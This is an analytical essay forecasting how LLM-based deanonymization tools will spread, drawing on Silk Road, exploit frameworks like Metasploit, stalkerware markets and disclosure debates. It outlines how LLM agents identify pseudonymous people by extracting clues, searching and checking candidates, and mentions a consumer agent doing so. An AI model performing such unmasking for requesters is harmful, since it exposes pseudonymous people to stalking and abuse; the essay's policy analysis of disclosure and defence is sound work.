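# How fast AI tools for investigating people will spread: a forecast from the history of exploit frameworks and stalkerware

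## From a published attack to a tool anyone can use

Open-source intelligence (OSINT) means finding out about a person or event from publicly available information, such as old forum posts, company registers, photographs and social media profiles. Journalists, police officers and private investigators rely on it. One of its harder tasks is deanonymization, which means linking a pseudonymous account or record to a real person or to another account of the same person. This used to take patience and some skill, but large language models (LLMs) can now do much of the work. LLMs are AI systems trained on text that can read, write, reason and, with the right tools, search the web. In LLM-based OSINT, the model does the searching, reading and matching.

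### The same job by hand and by machine

In the spring of 2013 Gary Alford, an investigator at the US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service, wanted to know who ran Silk Road, an online marketplace best known for illegal drugs. The operator called himself Dread Pirate Roberts. According to Business Insider's *How an IRS agent discovered the identity of the Silk Road kingpin*, Alford searched Google for posts from a particular range of dates. He found a message by a user named "altoid", written just before the site opened, asking whether anyone had seen Silk Road yet. Anyone who knew about the site that early might well have been involved in it, so Alford read altoid's other posts. Altoid had deleted one message, but it was preserved in another user's reply, and it contained an email address that included a full name. Sophos' *Silk Road founder was tracked down by a googling tax agent* (2015)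 reports that a search for that name led to Ross Ulbricht, a young Texan who admired the same free-market economist as Dread Pirate Roberts.

The search took much of a weekend. *The Tax Sleuth Who Took Down a Drug Lord*, Popper's article for the New York Times, describes Alford in his living room, scrolling through chat rooms and old blog posts long after his fiancée had gone to bed. The name was only a lead at that point. Alford testified at the trial that the post with the email address let him get a warrant for Ulbricht's Google mail, Courthouse News reported. A jury convicted Ulbricht in 2015, and he received a presidential pardon in January 2025.

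*The Heroic IRS Agent Story Should Raise More Questions*, by emptywheel, casts doubt on whether the story is the whole truth about the investigation, partly because Alford entered Ulbricht's name in a federal database in early June 2013, which should have alerted the other investigators much sooner. But that doubt concerns what the government did with the name. Finding the name took a search engine and someone who could see why an early date mattered.

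In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published transcripts of interviews that an AI interviewer had held with 1,250 professionals, 125 of them scientists, about how they use AI at work, after removing some identifying details. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) ran the scientists' transcripts through an LLM agent, which is an LLM that carries out a task over many steps by itself, using tools such as web search. In their worked example, the agent pulls the identifying facts out of one conversation, searches the web for a person who fits them, and then checks the candidate against each fact. They report that this takes minutes, while it could take a dedicated human investigator hours. Li (2026) had already tried something similar on the same transcripts in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, where each attempt took about four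 minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

The two jobs differ. Alford started from a website and had to find an account before he could find a person, and his target had left an email address in plain view. The agent had only a description of somebody's research, but scientists publish under their own names, which makes them easier to look up than the owner of a drug market. The reasoning is the same in both cases: collect small facts, search for someone who fits, and check. Lermen and colleagues make the same point about their results in general. They say a skilled investigator would also notice the clues their models use, and that the difference is the cost. They cite a thesis on the Silk Road evidence when they say that people used to reserve this sort of manual effort for high-value targets.

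### Exploits, stalkerware and other terms

An attack that researchers can run at low cost may still be hard for an untrained person with a grudge to carry out. Computer security has decades of experience with this gap, and much of the vocabulary for describing it comes from that field.

An exploit is code or a method that takes advantage of a particular software flaw, and writing one usually requires understanding that flaw. An exploit framework is a reusable toolkit that packages many exploits together with the steps that follow a break-in. The best-known is Metasploit, which is free and was created by the programmer HD Moore. As *Shattered Windows* (Rich, 2013) explains, the user picks an exploit, combines it with a payload (the code that runs once the attacker is inside) and launches the attack, which is far less work than coding it all by hand. Metasploit's many contributors turn newly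 public exploits into ready-made modules, sometimes within hours, making those attacks available to every Metasploit user.

In 2011 the security researcher Josh Corman summed this up as "HD Moore's Law", which holds that "Casual Attacker power grows at the rate of Metasploit". The word "casual" matters because Metasploit made less skilled attackers more capable, while highly skilled attackers could already write their own exploits.

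A commodity tool is one that someone without specialist skill can get and use, because the technique comes packaged. The skill required varies. Metasploit users need to know something about networks, while phone app users need almost no technical knowledge.

A dual-use tool has a legitimate purpose but can easily be used for harm. Companies use Metasploit to attack their own systems and find the holes before someone else does, so Rich declines to call it bad, while granting that people can misuse it. An LLM with web search is much more dual-use, since most of its uses don't involve investigating anyone. Even among investigators, a historian trying to find out who wrote an unsigned letter and a stalker trying to find out who runs an account are asking for much the same thing.

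Stalkerware is consumer software that one person installs on another's phone or computer to monitor them secretly. Unlike exploits, which target machines, it targets a particular person, and its makers sell it as a finished product to people who could not have built it themselves. It is probably the closer precedent for who will end up using LLMs to investigate people, while exploit frameworks are the closer precedent for how a technique gets out of the research literature.

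Diffusion is the spread of a technique or tool among its potential users over time. It differs from availability, because a program that anyone can download has hardly diffused if only 50 people use it.

### Four stages and the evidence for each

The route from a finding to a widely used tool has four stages:

1. Publication: someone describes a technique in public and shows that it works.
2. Reproduction: someone else gets it to work.
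3. Packaging: someone builds it into a thing that other people can use without understanding it.
4. Adoption: many people use it.

Publication is the easiest to date because papers, talks and blog posts are dated. But somebody may have used a technique before the public learned of it. In January 2026, Li thought it plausible that motivated attackers had already found the same method.

We know an attack has been reproduced when people without the first group's materials report succeeding with it. For example, Li withheld the prompts, tools and code for the attack on the interview transcripts, but about a month later, in February 2026, Lermen and colleagues reported a successful attack on the same transcripts with their own agent. They specialize in this kind of work, so their success is weak evidence of how an amateur would have fared. A criminal who gets a published technique working has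 no reason to report it, so any date for this stage is the latest possible date.

The sign that an attack has been packaged is a product, module or service that a non-specialist can operate. With exploits this is often easy to see because Metasploit modules are public, but packaging in criminal markets is less visible. Rich noted in 2013 that criminals had their own toolsets, some with better customer support than most security products.

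LLM-based OSINT is unusual because a company can package it without meaning to. *Цукерберг собрал идеальный комбайн для деанона, назвав новинку умным помощником* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian-language news report, describes a two-day test of Muse, the consumer personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026. Journalists from the outlet Hunterbrook found that Muse could match pseudonymous accounts to real names and link several accounts to one owner. They needed no special tools or OSINT skills, and nobody had to write a deanonymization module. Meta had built Muse to book trips, fill in forms and shop, and had also given it a search over posts on Meta's own networks. Outside assistants lack this search because Meta offers no general way to search those posts.

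Li found that ordinary consumer LLM services with web search did about as well as purpose-written code. This blurs the line between reproducing a technique and packaging it as a tool, because reproducing it and using it may both require only typing a request.

Adoption is the hardest stage to measure. The usual evidence is indirect and includes installation counts, detections by security software, incident reports, court cases, and surveys. Each counts something different, and each misses people who never get caught. User figures for LLM agents don't help much either, because they give only an upper limit on how many people use an agent to investigate somebody, and that limit is almost certainly far above the actual number.

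A published technique can also take many years to become widely usable. Lermen and colleagues trace their attack back to one by Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov, who showed in 2006 that they could identify people in a supposedly anonymous set of Netflix film ratings by matching it to public profiles on the film site IMDb. The work became famous, but ordinary pseudonymous accounts stayed largely safe for most of the next twenty years. Until LLMs could read untidy text, attacks of this type needed structured data, such as tables of ratings, and the alternative was slow manual work by skilled people.

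### What a researcher can hold back

Withholding means publishing a finding but not the prompts, code, agent settings or data that others would need to repeat it directly. Deanonymization researchers did this well before LLMs, and Lermen and colleagues point to the Netflix work as one precedent. The things a researcher might keep back differ a good deal in how much their absence costs a would-be copier:

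- Prompts, the written instructions to the model. A good prompt can take a lot of trial and error, or none. Iyyer (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, found that the newest models can often name the author of a text in reply to one simple question, without web access, provided the author has published enough writing online.
- Code, meaning the programs that feed in profiles, store candidates and rank the matches. It matters most to somebody who wants to process thousands of accounts, and hardly at all to somebody who is curious about one.
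- Agent settings, such as which tools the agent may use and how they are configured.
- Data. Lermen and colleagues kept their processed data private because it consisted of real people's profiles. Often, though, the data belongs to someone else. Li wrote to Anthropic within a day of the interview release and suggested taking the transcripts down, at least for a time. Anthropic answered that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and clarified this in the dataset's description. As of January 8, 2026 it had done nothing further, and the transcripts were still there for the next group to use.
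- Access to the model. This is the strongest lever, and usually only the company that makes the model can pull it. Li used widely available LLMs, and Lermen and colleagues used commercial models that any paying customer can reach, so in neither case was there any access for the researchers to withhold.

Publishing an attack always makes public the idea, the fact that it works, and its success rate, without which the paper would hardly be a finding. Knowing that it works may be especially useful, since a person who knows an approach succeeds can keep trying after several failures, where someone without that knowledge might give up. The success rate helps a copier judge whether the effort is likely to be worthwhile. In practice, researchers disclose more than this minimum. Li outlines the procedure. Lermen and colleagues describe their method step by step, name the models behind much of it,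 and report what the agent cost to run.

So withholding does not affect publication or a finished product that somebody else has built. It can only have an effect between those stages, by making the attack slower to reproduce or more work to package.

### How fast, by whom, and does withholding matter?

The publication, reproduction and at least one case of accidental packaging of LLM-based OSINT all happened in 2026. That is quick, but the Netflix attack is a reason not to assume that the later stages will go as fast. Exploits and stalkerware have longer records, which give some idea of how long it tends to take for many people to use a method once anyone could.

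Who uses these tools arguably decides how much harm they do. The victims will differ depending on whether a tool mostly reaches police and professional investigators, fraudsters, or jealous former partners. These groups also differ in skill, money and patience, so the same drop in difficulty won't increase use equally among them.

It is unclear whether withholding the code matters. Lermen and colleagues justify publishing by saying that any moderately sophisticated actor can already do what they did, but they justify keeping the code private by saying that its release would make a similar attack trivial. Both statements can be true if withholding the code stops only unsophisticated people, and if those people would have used it. Neither condition is obvious, because the consumer products now on sale can be used without any code.

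## Four views on whether withholding prompts and code matters

Security professionals were arguing about this question long before LLMs could search the web. They disagreed about publishing offensive security tools, which are programs that testers write to break into clients' systems with permission but that criminals can also use. The argument intensified on Twitter in 2019. Andrew Thompson, who worked at FireEye, a company that investigated break-ins, had written a blog post opposing the public release of such tools. Testers and defenders responded in tweets and long posts.

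Four positions on LLM-based OSINT come from that quarrel and from research on stalkerware. Some people think researchers should withhold their prompts and code, and others think they should publish them. Some think the choice makes little difference, because anyone can use the same models. Others would focus instead on the shops, platforms and payment companies that help a tool reach its users. These positions can overlap, and Lermen and colleagues defend two in a single paper.

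### Withhold the code, because it replaces skill

The case for withholding has three premises:

1. Many people who would misuse a technique can't build a tool for it.
2. Ready-made code means they don't have to.
3. The people they would attack can't protect themselves in time.

If all three are true, releasing code creates new attackers and does little for their victims.

Bejtlich, a former chief security strategist at FireEye, argues in *Security community tools help intruders* that public tools reduce the skill intruders need. He says that intruders once had to develop their own tools, and that security researchers and penetration testers (the people companies hire to attack them) now do this work for them. In his view public researchers are at least as good as most of the top intrusion groups, so even strong groups use public tools. The top groups are few and don't attack everybody, but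 a released tool also reaches everyone else, down to "the lowest financially-motivated criminals". Bejtlich adds that investigators lose a clue, because they can learn little about an intruder's identity from a tool that anyone could have downloaded.

In TechTarget's *Metasploit Review*, written shortly before Metasploit turned ten, Pete Lindstrom, an analyst at the research firm Spire Security, granted that an organization could lower its own risk by testing itself with Metasploit. But he thought the tool significantly raised the combined risk to everyone, because attackers "can hit long before most organizations have time to patch".

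No patch can protect people from deanonymization, and deleting a post may come too late, as it did for Ulbricht. Lermen and colleagues give this lack of defenses as a reason for secrecy in their paper's "Open Science" statement. They write that releasing their code "would needlessly make it trivial for someone to attempt a similar attack" on people who really are anonymous.

A much larger case of withholding comes from cryptography. On December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government and restricted access to the findings, and they are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They could hardly keep the weaknesses' existence secret, since they want everyone to move to newer standards based on different mathematics.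 They plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027.

With software exploits, secrecy gives users time to install a fix that already exists. People with ten years of pseudonymous posts have no such fix, so secrecy only delays the harm to them. The delay still helps someone who would otherwise be exposed this year. Releasing the code would not help these people fix anything, though that is the usual excuse for releasing it.

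Anthropic doesn't always withhold the details of attacks. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two other attacks in some detail. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the other worked on a reduced version of the AES cipher. Neither affected any system in use. The difference between July and December seems to be whether people were relying on what was broken.

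Patrick Fussell, who runs IBM's simulated attacks on clients, has moved towards withholding because AI models now train on published write-ups of attack techniques. He explains in IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data* that he used to stand somewhere in the middle of the tools debate, because sharing among professionals usually did more good than harm. Using a published technique took skill, and less experienced attackers had to read carefully, set up a lab and work through their failures, which gave defenders time. Now an attacker with "a half decent model and a bit of patience" can get much further. Fussell expects the most advanced work to move into private channels.

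Fussell's argument is hard to reconcile with the usual compromise, in which researchers publish the method and withhold the code. If a model can turn a description into a working program, publishing the method gives away much of what the researchers meant to withhold. Acting on his worry would mean withholding more than the code, which few academics would accept, because a paper without a method is close to an announcement.

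#### The objection that attackers get the tools anyway

Restricted tools leak, and the standard example is Cobalt Strike, a commercial program for controlling machines after a break-in. Its makers vet their buyers, but *Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"*, a long reply to Thompson, reports that most of the Cobalt Strike servers visible on the internet ran cracked copies. It also cites the US National Security Agency, which lost its own hacking tools to a group called the Shadow Brokers. The same thing happened more recently to Shellter, another commercial tool. Tom's Hardware's *Popular industry security tool repurposed by cybercriminals to deploy infostealer malware* quotes the Elastic Security Labs researchers who reported the misuse, and who concede that vendors' efforts to keep such tools in legitimate hands are "imperfect".

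These examples all involve a tool that somebody had distributed, or at least used regularly. Lermen and colleagues have no customers who could leak their code, so anyone copying it has to rebuild it. The objection then becomes that criminals would build their own. In *Adding to the Dialogue*, daniel-infosec calls this the most valid argument on the other side and accepts that they would. But they would have to spend time and money, and attackers have limited amounts of both.

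That is a good reply when rebuilding the missing code takes a lot of work, but for LLM-based OSINT on a single target, rebuilding it may take very little.

### Publish the code, because defenders learn from it

Supporters of public tools usually begin by claiming that criminals are already ahead. HD Moore told TechTarget that nearly every recent Metasploit exploit for browsers and similar programs had first appeared in real attacks, and that his contributors had then written clean versions. David Litchfield, a well-known vulnerability researcher, compared testers to car mechanics, who can't fix an engine without tools. If Metasploit didn't exist, he said, criminals would write their own tools and defenders would have none. The security researcher Amit Serper made the same point about Empire, a free toolkit for controlling Windows machines. In a tweet reproduced in Miessler's *Comparing Offensive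 Security Tooling and Gun Control*, Serper writes that "The red team's purpose is to improve the blue team", meaning that testers attack so that defenders get better. If Empire is taken away, he argues, attackers will create something that defenders have never seen.

A working attack also puts pressure on companies. When Metasploit began, many software vendors denied or played down the flaws that researchers reported to them, and a program that exploited a flaw showed that it was real. Privacy International's *In Defense of Offensive Hacking Tools* describes an ethical hack as proof against a company's claim that its product is secure. *Should there be restrictions on the release of hacking tools?*, a 2019 post by the blogger scriptjunkie, argues that defenses against whole classes of attack tend to appear only after someone shares an implementation. For example, it credits Mimikatz, a program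 that extracts passwords from Windows, with prompting two successive protections in Windows.

scriptjunkie's outline covers both sides, and it includes two benefits that have nothing to do with vendors. Free code gives people without money or connections a way into the profession. It has also helped individuals and small groups expose companies that sold surveillance software to human rights abusers. That second benefit has a close parallel in OSINT, where a reporter with no budget might use the same agent as a stalker.

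The reply to Thompson makes the case most carefully. Thompson divided a threat into motive, capability and opportunity, and counted a new vulnerability as opportunity and a tool that exploits it as capability. The reply instead counts knowledge of a vulnerability as a capability, though an immature one, and the insecure system that somebody left exposed as the opportunity. Defenders can't do much about an attacker's motive or knowledge, but they can remove opportunities, and free tools show them where to look. Public tools also have a disadvantage for attackers, since security products come to recognize the popular ones.

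Some of this argument also applies to deanonymization. Li argues that open reporting lets others "reproduce and measure" the threat under controlled conditions. Lermen and colleagues suggest that anyone about to release a dataset could first check whether LLM agents can identify the people in it. A tested, public tool would make that check much easier, and someone could have run it on the Anthropic interviews before their release. Secrecy also makes the research harder to verify. Lermen and colleagues had to judge by hand whether their agent had named the right scientists, and they say nobody can fully verify the accuracy of either their attack or Li's.

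*Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that for a full attack such as the one on HAWK, researchers can release the code and let anyone confirm that it recovers keys. But deanonymization researchers could offer a comparable demonstration only by naming real people.

Companies that sell to testers also defend release today. *The Pentest-Tools.com vulnerability research manifesto* says the company builds exploits for flaws that criminals already use and that have no public exploit, so that testers can keep up. The company sells the product that contains those exploits, but the argument doesn't depend on who is making it.

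#### The objection that most potential victims can't learn

Miessler would judge a tool by whether the people it exposes can improve as a result. He leans heavily towards more public tools where organizations can learn from them, and he is willing to discuss controls where learning is impossible or pointless. He also reproduces a tweet about a 2018 Gartner survey of 3,160 organizations that employed a chief information officer, 35% of which had no cybersecurity staff. Organizations without such staff do not learn from public tools, though they eventually find out when someone has used one.

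Litchfield came to doubt his own side for a similar reason. In 2003 the SQL Slammer worm, based largely on code he had presented at a conference, hit 75,000 unpatched systems, though a patch was available. Litchfield told TechTarget that the episode "shook my academic bubble". He still thinks researchers should do the work, but now thinks they must consider the effects of their disclosures.

Pseudonymous users are less able to protect themselves than a company without security staff, because their old posts are what the reply to Thompson calls the opportunity, and they can't take most of them back. Defenders of release can answer that the information is needed by platforms, model developers and dataset publishers, which are far fewer than the users, employ engineers, and can each act on what they learn.

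This reply is a good argument for publishing the finding but a weaker one for publishing the code, because Lermen and colleagues could share their code privately with a platform or a dataset's owner. The reply to Thompson expresses distrust of such arrangements and argues that restricted groups produce a false sense of security, but its main examples are a commercial product with many customers and a spy agency's arsenal, both of which carry more risk than sharing code with half a dozen platforms.

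A private report can also fail because the recipient does very little, as happened when Li wrote to Anthropic. People who favor full disclosure, which means telling the public about a flaw at once, would find this familiar.

### Withholding changes little, because the public model is the tool

Writing an exploit requires understanding the flaw it attacks, whereas LLM-based OSINT uses a product that works as designed and supplies most of the skill. Someone who accepts this can argue that withholding a prompt keeps back a small, replaceable part of the attack.

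Lermen and colleagues make this argument under the heading "Decision to publish". They write that the capabilities are already widely available and that "Any moderately sophisticated actor can already do what we do" with public LLMs and embedding models (models that turn text into lists of numbers so a program can quickly find similar texts). They say their agent's capability "comes for free". They gave the agent a summary of a person's profile and asked who the person was.

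Li also thinks publishing adds limited risk, because LLM agents are widely available and the attack doesn't require special infrastructure or advanced technical skill.

The December announcement on cryptography lends this view some support. Two companies separately found cryptographic weaknesses within what they call recent months, which suggests that the knowledge would not have stayed secret for long if one of them had kept quiet. Their statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had written that week that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. But the companies are defending their decision to look for weaknesses, and they still withheld the methods. Both also had unreleased models, which most adversaries don't have. Deanonymization researchers used commercially available models, so the argument from independent discovery is stronger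 in their case.

Models that write software also weaken the case for withholding code. If a researcher publishes the steps but withholds the program, a coding agent may be able to write it.

#### The objection that being able to do something isn't the same as doing it

Gary Alford found the name behind Silk Road using information available to anyone with a web browser, yet almost nobody else found it. Moderately sophisticated actors are still a small minority of the people who might want to unmask someone. Others will type one question, get a refusal or a wrong name, and stop. Trend Micro's *Do Security Blogs Enable Vibe-Coded Cybercrime?* similarly found that AI could turn most published security reports into a significant starting point for malware, but someone with technical expertise still had to finish the working tool.

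Those who think withholding changes little can reply that this gap closes by itself. Lermen and colleagues expect that with future LLMs, and without countermeasures, the attack will be "within the means of basically all adversarial actors". Trend Micro's finding describes the models of its time, and coding agents have improved a great deal since. A person who gives up after one failed attempt this year may well succeed with the same question next year without having learned anything. The disagreement is then about how long withholding code matters, and even 18 months would matter to some people.

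### How Lermen and colleagues can hold both positions

Publishing the paper and withholding the code are separate decisions, so there are three situations to compare: no paper, a paper without code, and a paper with code.

The choice is between publishing no paper and publishing one without code. The benefit of publishing is large, because users, platforms and model developers learn of a risk they may not have known about. The harm would fall mainly on people whom a newly inspired attacker might target, and Lermen and colleagues think it is small because capable attackers need no inspiration. They are a little less confident in their post about the paper, where they acknowledge "some risk of accelerating misuse" but say they believe publishing is right nevertheless.

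A paper warns defenders with or without its code, so releasing the code adds less for most of them. The possible harm from releasing it comes from people who want to run the attack but can't assemble it themselves.

The code they withheld covers two different things. One is an agent that investigates one person at a time. The other is a pipeline for matching whole collections of accounts. It extracts identifying details from every profile, searches for similar profiles, has a model reason about the best candidates, and sets a threshold for how sure it must be before it names anyone. The case for secrecy is much stronger for the pipeline, because building it well takes engineering.

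Timing also helps explain why their two positions are consistent for now. They say they want to document the threat "while it is nontrivial to execute", so they expect the skill barrier that justifies withholding their code to disappear.

Li combines the positions somewhat oddly, calling the added risk limited but declining to release detailed prompts or ways around safeguards, "particularly given the attack's low barrier to execution". Li presumably thinks that when an attack is already easy, the remaining details are worth guarding, though one might expect a low barrier to make secrecy pointless. Guarding them makes sense if a novice would have trouble working them out. Li's own success with ordinary consumer services gives some reason to doubt that a novice would, although Li, as a researcher, already knew what to ask.

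### Control the shops, platforms and payments

Stalkerware researchers mostly don't argue about whether to publish code, because abusers in their field buy the software. A buyer needs a product, somewhere to find it and a way to pay, and each of these involves a company that can refuse.

Gibson, Frost and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the Monetization Ecosystem of Stalkerware*, reason that people make stalkerware for money, so cutting off the money should make the business unworkable. They searched the code of 6,432 Android apps for advertising, in-app purchases and links to outside payment pages, and found a source of revenue in about two-thirds of them. Of the apps that carried advertising, 99% used Google's AdMob, so Google could in principle end most of the advertising income. Butler (2023), in *Following the Money*, describes how the research led the team to work with the Coalition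 Against Stalkerware, which brings together security companies, survivors' networks and police.

Citizen Lab's *The Predator in Your Pocket* (2019) treats stalkerware as an industry. It examines the companies' marketing and public policies, and whether the companies comply with Canadian privacy law. A companion legal report describes a growing marketplace of spyware, both online and in the major app stores. Köver, a journalist writing for the German site netzpolitik.org, describes digital stalking as a continuation of an old form of violence and holds PayPal partly responsible because it processes payments for the companies involved.

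For LLM-based OSINT, this view implies that academic papers matter little, because hardly any abuser will read one. It matters more whether somebody sells a cheap, well-advertised service for identifying who is behind an account, or whether an assistant that people already have on their phones will do it when asked.

#### The objection that a general-purpose product can't be pulled from the shelf

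Even for stalkerware, restricting the trade in one place tends to move it elsewhere. In October 2020 Google changed its Play Store terms to ban stalkerware. Gibson and colleagues found Google's billing code in 57% of the apps that predated the change and in 15% of those first seen after it. But the apps had shifted to other payment processors, and more than 140 were still in the store. Gibson and colleagues concluded that shops, payment companies and others would have to act together.

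Products with respectable uses pose a deeper problem. *A Global Survey of Android Dual-Use Applications Used in Intimate Partner Surveillance* (2022) points out that abusers can easily repurpose apps for locating a child or a lost phone, and that app stores carry such apps around the world. *The Spyware Used in IPV*, a set of research slides on intimate partner violence, reports that Google restricted some advertising, search results and apps. The slides also say that dual-use apps "will/should remain on stores", so they call for better detection tools for victims.

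An LLM with web search is near the respectable end of that range. No shop will stop selling it, and nobody makes a separate payment to ask it about an ex-girlfriend. Model developers can refuse requests and monitor use, but Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about both, because much of the work looks like ordinary summarizing and searching. Open models, which people run on their own machines, have no monitoring.

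Someone who favors control at these points can reply that the product includes the data as well as the model. Lermen and colleagues call restricting access to data the most effective short-term measure. They suggest that platforms limit how fast anyone can pull user data, detect automated scraping and restrict bulk exports. These measures would also work against open models, which need the same posts. Meta already decides which assistants can search its networks, and it could restrict Muse as well.

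Data limits make it harder to match 50,000 accounts but barely affect somebody who reads one person's public posts, as a jealous partner does. Rate limits therefore protect against roughly the same people as withholding a pipeline does, and neither does much to prevent a single lookup.

### The facts on which the four views depend

Litvak (2020), in *VB2020*, a short article on a study of malware, observed that people had argued over offensive security tools for years with very little evidence on either side. Marcus Ranum, a veteran security engineer, had told TechTarget much the same. He once thought that Metasploit plainly increased risk, but came to see attackers and defenders as evolving together, and doubted that even days of discussion would settle whether the tool helped attackers or defenders more.

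In *Utilitarian Nightmare*, Caudill (2020) tried to replace the debate with questions for researchers to ask before releasing a tool. Could an attacker of average skill work out the attack without it? Is there a patch, and have people had time to install it? Would withholding the tool create a false sense of security? Caudill had once published the full details of a mistake in some ransomware, which helped victims recover their files but also showed the criminals what to fix. He was later unsure whether he had done the right thing.

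Many of his questions have factual answers, at least in principle. For LLM-based OSINT, five facts matter most:

- How quickly a published technique reaches people who couldn't have invented it. Lindstrom's argument requires attackers to move faster than defenders can patch. Serper's and Moore's arguments require defenders to catch up before the damage is done.
- Who takes the tools up. If most users are skilled people who would have built their own, withholding code stops few of them. Bejtlich thinks that releases mainly help the much larger number of less capable attackers. With stalkerware the buyers are often partners and former partners, who would never have written anything.
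- How close LLM-based OSINT already is to a commodity tool. If a person with no training can ask a consumer assistant about a stranger's account and usually get the right name, prompts and code have stopped being much of an obstacle. If the answers are often wrong, and the person can't tell which ones, some of the skill barrier is still there.
- What withholding actually delays, and for how long. It might hold up mass matching for a year and single lookups for no time at all, in which case Lermen and colleagues are right to withhold the pipeline and also right that the capability is already out.
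- What the other controls do. Google's change of terms clearly altered how stalkerware makers collected their money. Whether it reduced the number of people who spy on a partner is much harder to find out, and the same uncertainty applies to refusals by models and to limits on data.

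## How quickly published exploits are used

Software flaws are better documented than most techniques. A flaw usually gets a public number, a patch and a date, and security companies log the attacks that follow. Researchers can therefore measure how long people take to use a method once they know about it, and count the flaws that nobody used, which stories about famous attacks leave out.

### How a flaw becomes public

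Most publicly known software flaws have an entry in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which the US nonprofit MITRE maintains. Software makers, security companies and other approved organizations assign the CVE numbers. Ideally, a researcher tells the maker about a flaw privately, the maker releases a patch together with the CVE entry, and users install the patch before anyone publishes exploit code. By then, the code no longer works on most machines.

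The order varies because different people control each step, and some have no reason to wait. A criminal who finds a flaw starts using it without telling anyone. Open-source programmers often repair flaws in public, so anyone watching the project can work out what was wrong before the announcement. CVE entries are also slow to appear. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, found that an entry appears on average 40 days after its number is assigned, and that 80% of public exploits come out before the entry does.

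PaperCut, a program that manages office printers, shows how far the order can slip. In late August 2026 its maker told customers to install an emergency patch because attackers were already using a flaw in it. At that point the flaw had no CVE identifier, as Kovacs (2026), in *PaperCut Releases Emergency Patch for Exploited Zero-Day*, reported. (A zero-day is a flaw that attackers use before its maker has a patch for it.)

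Any figure for "time to exploit" therefore depends on which events mark the start and end of the interval. Studies choose different events, so their results can look contradictory when they aren't.

### Two days or 91 days

In *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines*, Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2020) measured how long it took for exploit code to become public. They searched two widely used public collections of exploit code for 75,807 flaws with CVE identifiers from a six-year period, and found exploits for 3,164. About 4.1% of the flaws had a public exploit within a year.

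For the flaws that did get an exploit, the median wait was two days and the mean was 91. Half of these exploits were out by the second day, so the slower half must have averaged at least 180 days for the mean to reach 91. Most public exploits therefore appear almost at once, and a minority turn up months or years later, perhaps when somebody finds a new use for an old flaw.

A forecaster who assumed a typical delay of 91 days would be late for at least half of the exploits and far too early for many of the others. Kenna Security's *The Flaw of Averages in Averaging Flaws* describes a hypothetical manager who makes this mistake, giving staff a month to install patches because exploit code arrives on average about a month after the patch.

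Both figures also leave out the other 96% of flaws. The typical flaw in the study never got a public exploit. A useful forecast therefore needs to estimate separately the chance that anyone will build a given tool and how long it will take if someone does.

The 4% is less reliable than the two-day median because it depends on where researchers look and what they count. In *Expected Exploitability*, Suciu, Nelson and colleagues (2021) collected public code for 21,849 of the roughly 103,000 flaws in their dataset, about a fifth. Much of it was proof-of-concept code, which typically only crashes or freezes the target to show that the flaw is real. A functional exploit achieves everything the flaw allows, such as taking over the machine. Suciu and colleagues found that the existence of a proof of concept was a poor predictor of a functional exploit.

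Sometimes a proof of concept is enough, though. Suciu and colleagues cite a Windows flaw from 2018 where published proof-of-concept code led to attacks within two days. In another case from that year, criminals needed only written technical descriptions to build an exploit into their toolkits.

### What an internet telescope recorded

Published exploit code does harm only when someone uses it. To find out when attacks begin, Pauley, Barford and McDaniel (2023), in *The CVE Wayback Machine*, used an "internet telescope", a set of machines that exist only to record who tries to connect to them. They rented about 300 servers at a time from Amazon's cloud, kept each for around ten minutes, then replaced it with one at a new address. The servers accepted every connection and recorded the data they received, but sent none back. Between March 2021 and March 2023, the telescope covered five million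 addresses.

They then searched the recordings using Cisco's rules for recognizing attacks. Searching recordings let them find attacks on a flaw from before anyone had announced it. They checked those early matches by hand and threw out flaws whose rules gave false alarms. That left about 146,000 attacks on 63 flaws.

For 90% of the flaws, the first attack came after the flaw was public. The few earlier attacks tended to come long before, sometimes hundreds of days, and some of those attackers were probably targeting different software and hit the flaw by accident. Attacks usually followed soon after publication, and half of all the attacks that Cisco's rules could not yet have blocked came in the first 30 days. An earlier study of malware on ordinary computers found that 93% of flaws were attacked within a week, but the telescope recorded a slower build-up.

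Only 39% of the flaws had a public exploit before the first attack. For about half of the flaws, the first attack came after the flaw was known but before the sources that Pauley and colleagues used had any record of a public exploit. Yet 95% of the individual attacks came after a public exploit existed. A few capable people seem to have needed only to know about a flaw to attack it. The telescope data don't establish that public code caused the later attacks, since most of them might have come later anyway.

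Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging component used in a huge number of programs, followed the same course in December 2021. Attacks surged as soon as it was public, and within days attackers developed variants that got past the first defenses. Attacks then faded, but rose again almost a year later. Pauley and colleagues suspect that attackers had by then moved on to older and more obscure systems that nobody had patched.

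Pauley and colleagues could see only attacks that arrived over the network and were aimed at Amazon's addresses. The 63 flaws they studied had all been attacked, so the study can't show how often flaws are attacked. But the telescope is a useful check on official records. For half of the flaws that also appear in the US government's catalog of exploited flaws, it recorded attacks more than 30 days before the government listed them, so delays calculated from such lists will tend to be too long.

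### Botnets and the number of people involved

The security company Trustwave set up honeypots, decoy machines that look vulnerable, in six countries to imitate five common business products. According to Dark Reading's *Botnets Send Exploits Within Days to Weeks After Published PoC*, attackers targeted one flaw within six days of the release of its proof-of-concept code and another within 17 days.

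Three botnets, which are networks of hijacked devices each controlled by one operator or group, sent nearly all of the attacks. Mozi alone accounted for 73%. When a botnet's operators add a new exploit, thousands of devices start using it, so one group's decision can look like mass adoption. The telescope study also found that few addresses sent attacks on newly published flaws, only about 3,600 of the 15 million that contacted the telescope.

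A few people can therefore quickly use an exploit against many machines. For deanonymization, the number of people using a tool may matter more, because someone with a grudge against one account holder will probably use the tool themselves rather than rely on a botnet operator.

### What it means to exploit a flaw in minus seven days

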